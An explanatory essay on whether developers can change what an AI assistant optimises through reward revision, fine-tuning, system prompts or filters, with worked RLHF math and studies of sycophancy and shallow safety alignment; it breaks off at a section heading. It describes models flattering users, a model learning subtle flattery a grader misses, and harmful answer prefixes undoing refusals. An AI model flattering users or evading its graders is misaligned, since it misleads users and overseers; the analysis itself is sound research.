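# Can a Developer Change What a Deployed AI Assistant Optimises, or Only Patch Its Outputs?

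## What a deployed assistant optimises and where a developer can intervene

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT consists of a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the software through which people use it. Companies adjust or replace their assistants several times a year, and some now describe the adjustments as changes of purpose. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI was claiming in October 2026 that GPT-5 had cut excessive agreement with users by more than two-thirds compared with the previous model.

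A company may say that its assistant now serves user wellbeing rather than engagement, which raises the question of what could have changed. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, and a company can measure it from its own logs as time spent, messages sent or return visits. User wellbeing is how well a person's life goes over weeks or longer. It differs from how pleased that person is with an answer, and no log records it directly.

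OpenAI's August 2025 post announced three different kinds of change. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback from users, which bears on how it trains the model. It promised new behaviour for one class of answers, those to weighty personal questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend. It also introduced a pop-up that suggests a break during long sessions, which may well reduce the time people spend in the product but does not change the model.

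Much of the evidence on this subject concerns sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, given because it pleases the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it narrowly as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Other work also counts flattery and moral reassurance, which may involve no false statement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user had adopted in 48% of cases. Agreement alone does not show sycophancy, since users are often right. The test set in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels each user claim as valid or not, so that a grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement where the claim needed correcting.

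Sycophancy matters here because it is the clearest case of pleasing someone without serving them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising language models for wellbeing, argues that sycophancy arises because affirming answers score well when the evaluation covers only the exchange itself.

### How a company makes an assistant

OpenAI described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published days after it withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users. The process starts with a base model, which has been trained on a very large body of text. That training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each continuation of a text is. A base model continues text, and further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant.

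In the first stage of post-training, the company collects responses it considers ideal, from human writers or existing models, and trains the base model to produce similar ones. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this over many prompts changes how the model answers in general.

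Each kind of score is a reward signal. OpenAI uses signals from several sources. The considerations it names include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A computer can check some answers directly, such as sums. For a quality such as helpfulness, the developer usually needs a reward model, a separate model trained on human rankings of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read.

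The weighting of the signals matters as much as the choice of signals. If a user submits a poor business plan, a candid answer scores well on accuracy and badly on approval, while a flattering answer does the reverse. The relative weight of the two signals determines which answer training makes more likely. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their weighting shape the final behaviour, and that each signal "has its quirks".

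Researchers call the resulting model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training shifts probability from some answers to others rather than deleting bad ones, and an answer that has become rare for one prompt may remain common for another. Post-training also changes the base model itself rather than adding a separate layer on top. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that reinforcement learning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so on his account there is no neutral core underneath to recover.

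OpenAI tests a trained model before fully releasing it. In the May 2025 account, the company describes automated tests of ability and personality, safety evaluations, and sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. A model that passes goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, where OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI has probably added tests since then. The contents page of its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, lists mental-health tests with simulated users and a check on cases that real users had flagged.

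A deployed assistant also includes the components around the model. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation. Filters may inspect what the user types and what the model produces. A memory feature stores facts about the user and inserts them into later prompts, and an interface presents the result. Lin calls the whole an LLM-based system, to distinguish it from the model, and advises evaluators to test the system because the same model can behave quite differently when the components around it change.

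A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. An assistant that appears to learn from its conversations is drawing on stored text that the product feeds back to it. The company may also use conversation logs to train a later model. A developer therefore cannot revise a released model's objective in place, so it has to train and release a successor.

A product's name doesn't reliably show whether this has happened. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex, its coding product, kept using the July version under the same name. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that release, distinguishes the versions by month.

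### What "optimise" can mean

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users disagree about what causes sycophancy. Some called it a byproduct of training and blamed human evaluators for rewarding agreement. Others thought it was a business decision to keep people on the platform. Both groups could be right, because "what ChatGPT optimises" has more than one meaning, and a company can change what ChatGPT optimises in one sense without changing it in the others.

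In the most literal sense, what an assistant optimises is its training objective, the quantity that training pushes up, made of the reward signals and their weights. Training uses this objective to adjust the model, but when the finished model answers a question, ordinarily nothing scores the answer or adjusts the model in response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* covers an exception, in which a developer has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them all with the reward model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. The more answers the model writes, the more strongly the reward model influences what the user sees, although the model's own weights don't change.

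The phrase can also refer to a learned goal, which the trained model itself may pursue and which may differ from the training objective. For example, a model that earned high reward for criticising weak business plans may have learned to assess plans accurately, or merely to find fault with them. If the training prompts contained only weak plans, both tendencies would have earned the same reward, and the difference would appear when someone submitted a good plan. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

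The word "goal" can mislead here. Lin would reserve terms such as belief, desire and intention for carefully specified functional roles. Here, a learned goal means only a tendency that steers a model's answers in a consistent direction across different situations. The term doesn't imply that the model experiences or wants anything. Whether present assistants have such stable tendencies or just a loose collection of habits is an empirical question.

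The selection criterion is the set of measurements a company uses to decide which version of a model to release. Engagement could shape the product through this criterion even if it were absent from every reward signal. If a developer trains several candidates and keeps releasing the one that brings people back most often, its assistant will tend to drift towards whatever brings people back. The pressure is weaker than in training, because a company chooses among a handful of candidates, while reinforcement learning compares enormous numbers of answers. But it recurs with every release, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year.

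In an August 2025 post, OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks but says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful. People do sometimes return for that reason, but they may also return out of habit or loneliness, or because the assistant always agrees with them. A count of visits cannot distinguish these reasons.

A company's new published aim is weak evidence of a new training objective, at least on the day of publication. The Model Spec says that OpenAI intends to optimise responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models, that sets out desired behaviour but not how the models are trained. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it does not want its models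 to pursue that goal autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods.

The distinction also matters legally. On 14 October 2026 Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, and alleged that the company had concealed features that make ChatGPT flatter people to keep them on the platform. Because the allegation concerns the company's purposes, proof that no reward signal counted engagement would help OpenAI's case but not settle it. It would not explain how OpenAI chose among finished models.

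### Where a developer can act

A developer can change the model's weights or the software around the model. Either kind of change can target a general criterion, meaning a standard for judging any answer, or specific outputs that the developer has named in advance. The table gives a typical intervention for each of these four combinations.

| | Targets a general criterion | Targets named outputs |
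|---|---|---|
| **In the weights** | Reward revision: change the reward signals or their weighting, then train again | Targeted fine-tuning: train further on model answers for one topic or one fault |
| **Around the model** | A system prompt that states an aim, such as the user's long-term interest | An output filter that blocks or replaces answers of a listed kind |

The right-hand column contains output patches, which target particular answers or topics and leave the general criterion unchanged. A patch such as a filter against instructions for self-harm may still be worth having, whatever behaviour the assistant is rewarded for.

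DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, is censored both by output filters and by its training. Lin explains that in the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship remains without these filters because post-training built it into the weights. Independent groups have since reduced the refusals by training the model further or editing its weights directly, and largely kept its other abilities. They could do this only because they had the weights. With a closed model such as those in ChatGPT, an outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell which part of the system produced it.

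A developer can also move a trait from one row to the other. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI has advised developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" in their system prompts, because the new model is briefer by default. Brevity that developers used to request in the prompt now presumably comes from training.

Retraining can itself be an output patch, so the table's order, from changes in the weights to changes around the model, is not a ranking from deep to shallow. Suppose a company adds a penalty for answers that open with "Great question!" and retrains the model. The company can truthfully say that it retrained the model to flatter less, but if user approval still dominates the reward, the model may simply flatter in the second paragraph instead. A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, yet one sentence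 in it about the user's long-term interest can affect answers on every subject for as long as the model follows it.

It is hard to tell whether a real update changed what a model optimises or only patched its outputs. In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The specific subject suggests targeted fine-tuning, but distress turns up in conversations of every kind, and a model that handles it better may have learned something broader than a set of approved replies. The percentage alone cannot settle this, but evidence from conversations unlike any that OpenAI trained on or tested would help.

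The update of 29 October 2026 to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free service, raises the same difficulty. OpenAI announced shorter answers and less flattery, but it published no sample conversations and no comparative results for the flattery, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The announcement therefore fits a revised reward about as well as it fits a narrow correction of tone. OpenAI did report that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 even after adjusting for length, and its score on a companion test about mental health fell from 51.73 to 48.68. If the change was in the weights, such losses are unsurprising because tone and knowledge share them. They also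 mean that an update announced with a narrow aim can have wider effects.

There are four competing views on which of these changes a developer can make and which are needed. The most optimistic is that revising the reward and retraining changes how the model behaves in general, including in situations the training never covered. A more pessimistic view is that retraining alters surface behaviour but leaves older tendencies in the weights, where an unusual prompt or a little further training can bring them back. A third view is that the state of the weights does not matter because users see only the outputs, so a developer that keeps finding and correcting the harmful ones has done enough. The fourth is that the objective lies in what the company chooses to measure, release and charge for, and that any repair to the model will erode unless those choices change.

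## The view that revising the reward changes the model

The most optimistic of the four views relies on the fact that, in reinforcement learning, reward signals score every answer the model writes in training, so changing them changes what training encourages in all of those answers at once. Its supporters can cite OpenAI's remark that the signals and their weighting shape behaviour, as well as the company's mistake of April 2025. That month's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

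The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, although OpenAI had intended none of this. If a badly chosen reward can cause faults across so many kinds of conversation, a better one should be able to improve just as many. However, OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model handled memory and newer data, so the ratings were only one of several possible causes.

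The other argument for the view comes from Lin, who points out that post-training alters the model's own weights, so two assistants built from one base model can behave quite differently. He concludes that developers should treat fine-tuning as substantive training and check what else it has changed. But even a run that merely teaches a model to stop opening with a compliment updates the weights, so Lin's point doesn't establish how much any particular run changes the model. People who think retraining alters only surface behaviour can agree with him that the change is in the weights.

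### How rewards set the probabilities of answers

The optimists' case is more precise when stated mathematically. Training that only maximised reward would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer scored well only because the reward model misjudged it. Developers therefore usually penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, commonly the assistant as it was after the supervised stage.

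For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model, and r(x,y) the reward. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started and gives the reward less influence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the same kind of objective to sycophancy but defines β the other way round, so that a larger value means more pressure from the reward.

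The best policy has a simple form:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

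β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_best)

The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_best, so no other policy does as well. (The line that solves for the reward also suggests how an auditor might try to work back from a policy to its reward.)

The ratio between the probabilities of two answers therefore equals their ratio in the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). In the example of the weak business plan, the main reward signal gives 1.0 to the candid answer and 0.6 to the agreeable one. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.2, the candid answer becomes exp(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the agreeable one and appears 88% of the time.

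Now the developer adds a thumbs-up signal that gives 0.4 to the candid answer and 1.0 to the agreeable one. The totals become 1.4 and 1.6, so the agreeable answer leads by 0.2 and the candid answer falls to 27%. The main signal is unchanged and still scores the candid answer higher. The developer can repair this by cutting the ratings to a third of their weight, or by keeping their full weight and subtracting a sycophancy penalty of 0.5 from the agreeable answer.

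| Reward signals | Candid answer's total | Agreeable answer's total | Candid answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 88% |
| Main signal and thumbs-up | 1.4 | 1.6 | 27% |
| Main signal and thumbs-up at one-third weight | 1.13 | 0.93 | 73% |
| Main signal, thumbs-up and sycophancy penalty | 1.4 | 1.1 | 82% |

This example illustrates the optimists' case. Modest changes in the weights moved the model from mostly candid to mostly flattering and back, without anyone writing a rule about business plans. The strength of the effect depends on β. With β at 1 instead of 0.2, the first two rows would give 60% and 45%, and the same mistake in the reward would have been much harder to notice.

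The reference model matters as much as the reward. If it gave the candid answer only 1% of the time, the main signal alone would raise that to about 7%. A developer who used the flattering model from the second row as the new reference and trained it on the main signal alone would get 73% candid answers instead of the original 88%. Removing a bad signal therefore doesn't restore the old model in one round of training unless the developer also goes back to the old starting point. OpenAI went back in April 2025, when it returned users to the previous version of GPT-4o.

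A model can be sycophantic before any reward is applied to it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The supervised stage, in which a model imitates example answers, generally added more sycophancy than any other. Training on preferences afterwards had mixed effects. On one measure, how often a model gives up correct answers under pressure from the user, it lowered the rate in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3. On that measure, all three models also had lower rates after the supervised stage than their base models had. Still, a developer who revises only the reward may be correcting habits that its own example answers taught.

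The derivation is also idealised. It treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the best policy for every one. A real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, and training samples a limited number of answers to a limited number of prompts. Experiments are needed to find out how the model will behave on prompts unlike these.

### The sycophancy reward in GPT-5

OpenAI tried the repair in the table's last row on a large scale. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, the company took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in post-training.

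OpenAI tested the result on a fixed set of messages likely to elicit sycophancy. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, which are 64% and 72% lower. OpenAI also sampled responses from early A/B tests with real users, though it called these figures preliminary. Compared with GPT-4o, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying ones.

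The card also compares retraining with the quicker remedy OpenAI had used in April 2025, when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night and started the full rollback the next day. OpenAI writes that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect on outputs than changes in post-training. OpenAI had just tried both, so its judgment is informed, but it gives no measurement comparing the two.

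The online result is the more persuasive of the two because real users wrote the messages, but it cannot establish that the new reward caused the fall. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI's account of its sycophancy work includes no version of GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score. OpenAI also does not say whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test results. If so, part of the improvement could be the model learning that grader's idea of sycophancy.

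Smaller experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the reward. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained five models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a reward from survey research. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In place of respondents, the experiment used several answers that one model had written to the same question. The full reward reduced sycophancy as much as a reward for factually correct answers did. When the experimenters removed the reward for accurate predictions, the reduction disappeared.

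That is good evidence that the composition of a reward matters, since the models and the data stayed the same, but weaker evidence about why it matters. Rewarding predictions alone worked nearly as well as the full reward, and the paper does not establish why. It also acknowledges that a difference in how widely the rewards varied could explain the results. The questions were synthetic and had fixed-form answers, whereas an assistant responding to someone's novel has far more ways to flatter.

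*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) earlier derived a penalty from the reward model itself. It trained a probe, a small classifier, to detect sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activations. The method then combined the probe's score with the original reward, using an adjustable weight, and optimised against the result. GPT-5's reward follows the same general plan, and both depend on how well the score detects sycophancy.

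*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, objects to the plan. It grants that GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that making it subtler is a large improvement, but raises the concern that in the longer term a model under such pressure learns to flatter without people noticing, which makes the flattery more dangerous.

The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the business-plan example has a third answer, which flatters too subtly for the grader to catch, and the reference model gives all three equally often. With the main signal and the full thumbs-up signal, the candid answer appears 16% of the time and each kind of flattery 42%. The penalty of 0.5 falls only on the open flattery, which drops to 6%, so the grader would record an 87% decline. Subtle flattery rises to 69%, and the candid answer reaches only 25%. These figures are invented and don't show that this happened in GPT-5,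 but they do show that measured sycophancy can fall a lot while actual sycophancy falls only a little, as long as users' approval keeps its full weight in the reward.

Evidence from people outside the company therefore counts for more than another internal score. Digital Trends, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026, says researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also says the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less prone to feed users' possible delusions or to foster an unhealthy reliance on it. OpenAI itself later reported that the share of responses following its policies in long simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 86% to roughly 99%. These results suggest that the improvement persisted beyond one model and one grader. However, they concern safety in a broader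 sense than the GPT-5 sycophancy score, so they can't be combined with 0.145 and 0.052 into a single series, and OpenAI changed much besides the reward between these models.

### Training a model's preferences

A more ambitious proposal is to find out what a model prefers and train those preferences directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large language models have preferences coherent enough for this to make sense. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and required each model to choose the outcome it would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how much the model favours it.

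Their statistical model treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If a language model's choices contradicted each other, no set of means and variances would predict them. The fit was better for larger language models, and circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) occurred in fewer than 1% of cases in the largest ones. Some of the preferences were ugly, and the researchers calculated, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

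The team then tried to replace the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six Americans with profiles from census data, and each voted. Fine-tuning moved the small model's probability of answering A towards the share of citizens who chose A, while a second term in the objective kept its internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values. On 2,550 test questions, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

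Mazeika and colleagues contrast this with methods that modify surface behaviour. But they used supervised fine-tuning to train the model's choice between two letters, so their method differs more in what they hoped to change than in how they changed it. The test was also fairly close to the training. The 10,196 training questions drew on only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 questions on average, and the test questions mostly put familiar outcomes into new pairs. In a harder check, the researchers asked open-ended questions and counted how often the model named the option it gave the highest utility. It did so 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% after. The researchers read this as the model still using its utilities, but after the retraining the utilities failed to predict the open-ended answer in seven cases out of ten.

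Later work has questioned whether the elicited preferences are stable enough to serve as a target. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o, but offered a neutral option. The model chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this point, finding that models often express indifference by always answering with the same letter. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split. But neither team found an even split across all countries under forced choice. GPT-4o may have slight leanings that affect its answers only when it has no neutral option, and it is doubtful that these count as values.

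A model's preferences also depend on context. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the rankings held up when they varied the language, punctuation and option labels, and even when they placed the questions inside software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. Five models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of preferences across subjects survived, but the exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. An assistant's real work consists of tasks like these, so preferences adjusted in a questionnaire without a task might not carry over at the same strength.

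The most damaging result for this approach comes from a test of behaviour in Zhou and Ackerman (2026), *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, since utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which the sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who did not know the outcome at stake preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, although simply telling the models to make an effort improved the work in 25 of them.

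The models could therefore write better, but their professed preferences did not lead them to. This tests only one way a preference might matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and what they refused to do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points to a similar gap between answers and conduct, citing research by Huang and colleagues in which different models professed nearly identical values but often acted otherwise. A developer could thus train an assistant to rank a user's long-term welfare above another hour of chat, confirm the ranking with thousands of paired questions, and still release a model that flatters users.

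### Why a reward need not become the model's goal

The view also faces an objection in principle. The objection's name and best-known statement come from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward shapes a model during training, but the trained model does not necessarily aim at reward. The mechanics described earlier support his argument, since a high score strengthens whatever internal process produced the answer, and that process may have little to do with what the developer meant to measure. Mazeika and colleagues draw the same distinction, writing that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

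A related doubt comes from the persona selection model, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put forward in 2026. On this account, roughly, a base model learns from its training text to portray many kinds of character, and post-training settles which of them the assistant will be. A reward for candour would then favour candid characters, along with the other traits they tend to have in the text. Optimists could welcome this, since it would explain how a narrow reward produces a broad change. But it would also mean that developers could not fully predict the result from the reward signals alone.

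An optimist's best reply is to concede the point about goals. The formula for the best policy contains only probabilities, not goals. In the business-plan example, the candid answer appears 88% of the time whether the model cares about candour, reward or nothing. Someone who wants to know how often ChatGPT will flatter its users needs those probabilities.

However, the reward fixes those probabilities only for the prompts used in training. A model trained under GPT-5's sycophancy penalty might have learned to weigh a user's claim against the evidence, or it might have learned which phrases the grader counts as flattery. Both lessons earn similar rewards on familiar conversations, but they lead to different behaviour in conversations unlike the grader's examples, perhaps in another language or three weeks into an exchange about someone's marriage. OpenAI drew its training conversations from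 the same kind of traffic in which it later measured the 69% and 75% reductions. Those figures are therefore strong evidence about ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about kinds of conversation that the training never included.

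## The view that retraining changes only surface behaviour

If retraining changes only surface behaviour, the fall in GPT-5's sycophancy scores is weak evidence of what remains in the weights. Revising the reward would then differ from patching outputs mainly in how many answers it affects.

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 supplied most of the arguments for this view. They describe the changes made by training as "superficial" or "shallow", but these words cover several different claims. They can mean that training teaches the model nothing new, that it alters only a small part of the network or of each answer, or that later training easily undoes its effects. Any one of these can be true without the others.

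### How little training makes an assistant

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. Alignment, the paper's term for the later training that makes a model follow people's wishes, then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can already write like an encyclopaedia, a patient adviser or a forum troll, and on this hypothesis alignment mostly makes one of these styles likely.

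To test the idea, the team trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of leading assistants of April 2023. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of Google's Bard in 58%.

Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model refusing a harmful request, yet it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and did worse when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests the model may have learned the form of a refusal better than when to give one.

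If the hypothesis is right, a developer could still use training to reduce flattery, because training controls which of its possible answers a model gives, including whether it praises a weak business plan. Training on a thousand examples also changed the model's manner on many kinds of prompts. But if a model's manner is that easy to change, a little further training might replace the new manner just as easily.

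Later work questioned how much of this view the evidence supports. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have relied on three separate arguments: that a model can be adapted with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a prompt alone. The paper also says that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and it offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that showing superficial methods can align a model to some degree doesn't show how much of ordinary alignment is superficial. A company's reinforcement learning may do everything that training on 1,000 examples does, and a good deal more.

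### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to an ability that fine-tuning seems to have removed. They used small models and artificial tasks so they would know exactly what each model had learned. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a. On those strings, the model could answer correctly either by learning to count b's or by counting a's and adding one.

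Models with little pre-training on counting b's relied on the coincidence, so they did well on strings where it held and badly on others. They also appeared to have lost the ability to count a's, but when the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it. Jain and colleagues call the small addition made by fine-tuning a "wrapper" because it transforms the output of an ability that is still there.

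The researchers also trained the models back towards the original task. Models that had known both tasks from the start recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. Where a wrapper had formed, recovery took about 3,000 steps, against 4,500 for a comparison model that had never learned to count a's. The difference is real but modest, and it is smaller where a wrapper had formed.

The same experiments show when wrappers don't form. Models with more practice on b learned to count it properly, as long as the coincidence in the fine-tuning strings was not perfect. In a companion experiment, a larger learning rate and strings without the coincidence changed the underlying computation. Training therefore produced a wrapper when a shortcut was enough for a perfect score and the model had no better ability to use.

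A second test used models that write short children's stories. The researchers taught them to include plot twists and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. One of the resulting models wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model reached 56% and the control 31%, so the first had evidently kept some of what it had learned about twists. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Almost all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories.

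These results concern abilities, but a developer who wants an honest assistant doesn't need to delete its ability to flatter. A competent model must be able to write a flatterer's lines in a play. The developer cares whether the model flatters a person who asks it for advice, and a model that keeps the ability may or may not do this.

### Where in an answer training takes effect

Refusing a harmful request is a matter of disposition, so it bears more directly on the question. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer a safety-trained model departs from the base model it came from. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that models write in. The researchers compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and of Gemma-7B.

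They started with 330 harmful requests and obtained a harmful answer to each from another model. They then gave both members of a pair the request and the first few tokens of that answer, and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the next token. For position k in the answer, the quantity they calculated was

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

where x is the request and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. This is the same divergence that appears in the training objective, applied to one token at a time. Repeating the calculation along every answer gave a curve of how far safety training had moved the model at each position.

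The safety-trained model's predictions differed from its base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the two were fairly close. If training had made the model avoid harmful content itself, the predictions should have differed throughout the answer.

The opening matters because refusals begin with stock phrases. The safety-trained Llama-2 model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to these requests. When the researchers started the base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same phrase cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had received any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that compliance seldom follows an apology.

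Training can reduce a bad behaviour by changing only how a model's answers begin. Suppose a model opens half its answers with praise, and 90% of those answers flatter the user to the end. If it never flatters otherwise, 45% of its answers are flattering. Training that cuts praising openings to 1% of answers reduces that share to 0.9%, even if the model is still as likely to keep flattering after it opens with praise. Reinforcement learning also scores only answers the model writes, so once almost none begin badly, there are almost no bad continuations left to penalise. Supervised examples don't fill this gap, because people rarely write a harmful opening followed by a correction.

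Qi and colleagues retrained a Llama-2 model on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully, breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. Its differences from the base model then extended much further into the answer. When the first five tokens of an answer were already harmful, the share of answers that ended harmfully fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty such tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. General quality declined slightly, with the model's win rate against a standard comparison model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

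This repair counts against the view that retraining can change only surface behaviour. The original training was shallow because the model could fit the data without learning more. A modest amount of the right data made the change deeper, although someone first had to notice which situations the training had missed.

### Why going back is easier than going on

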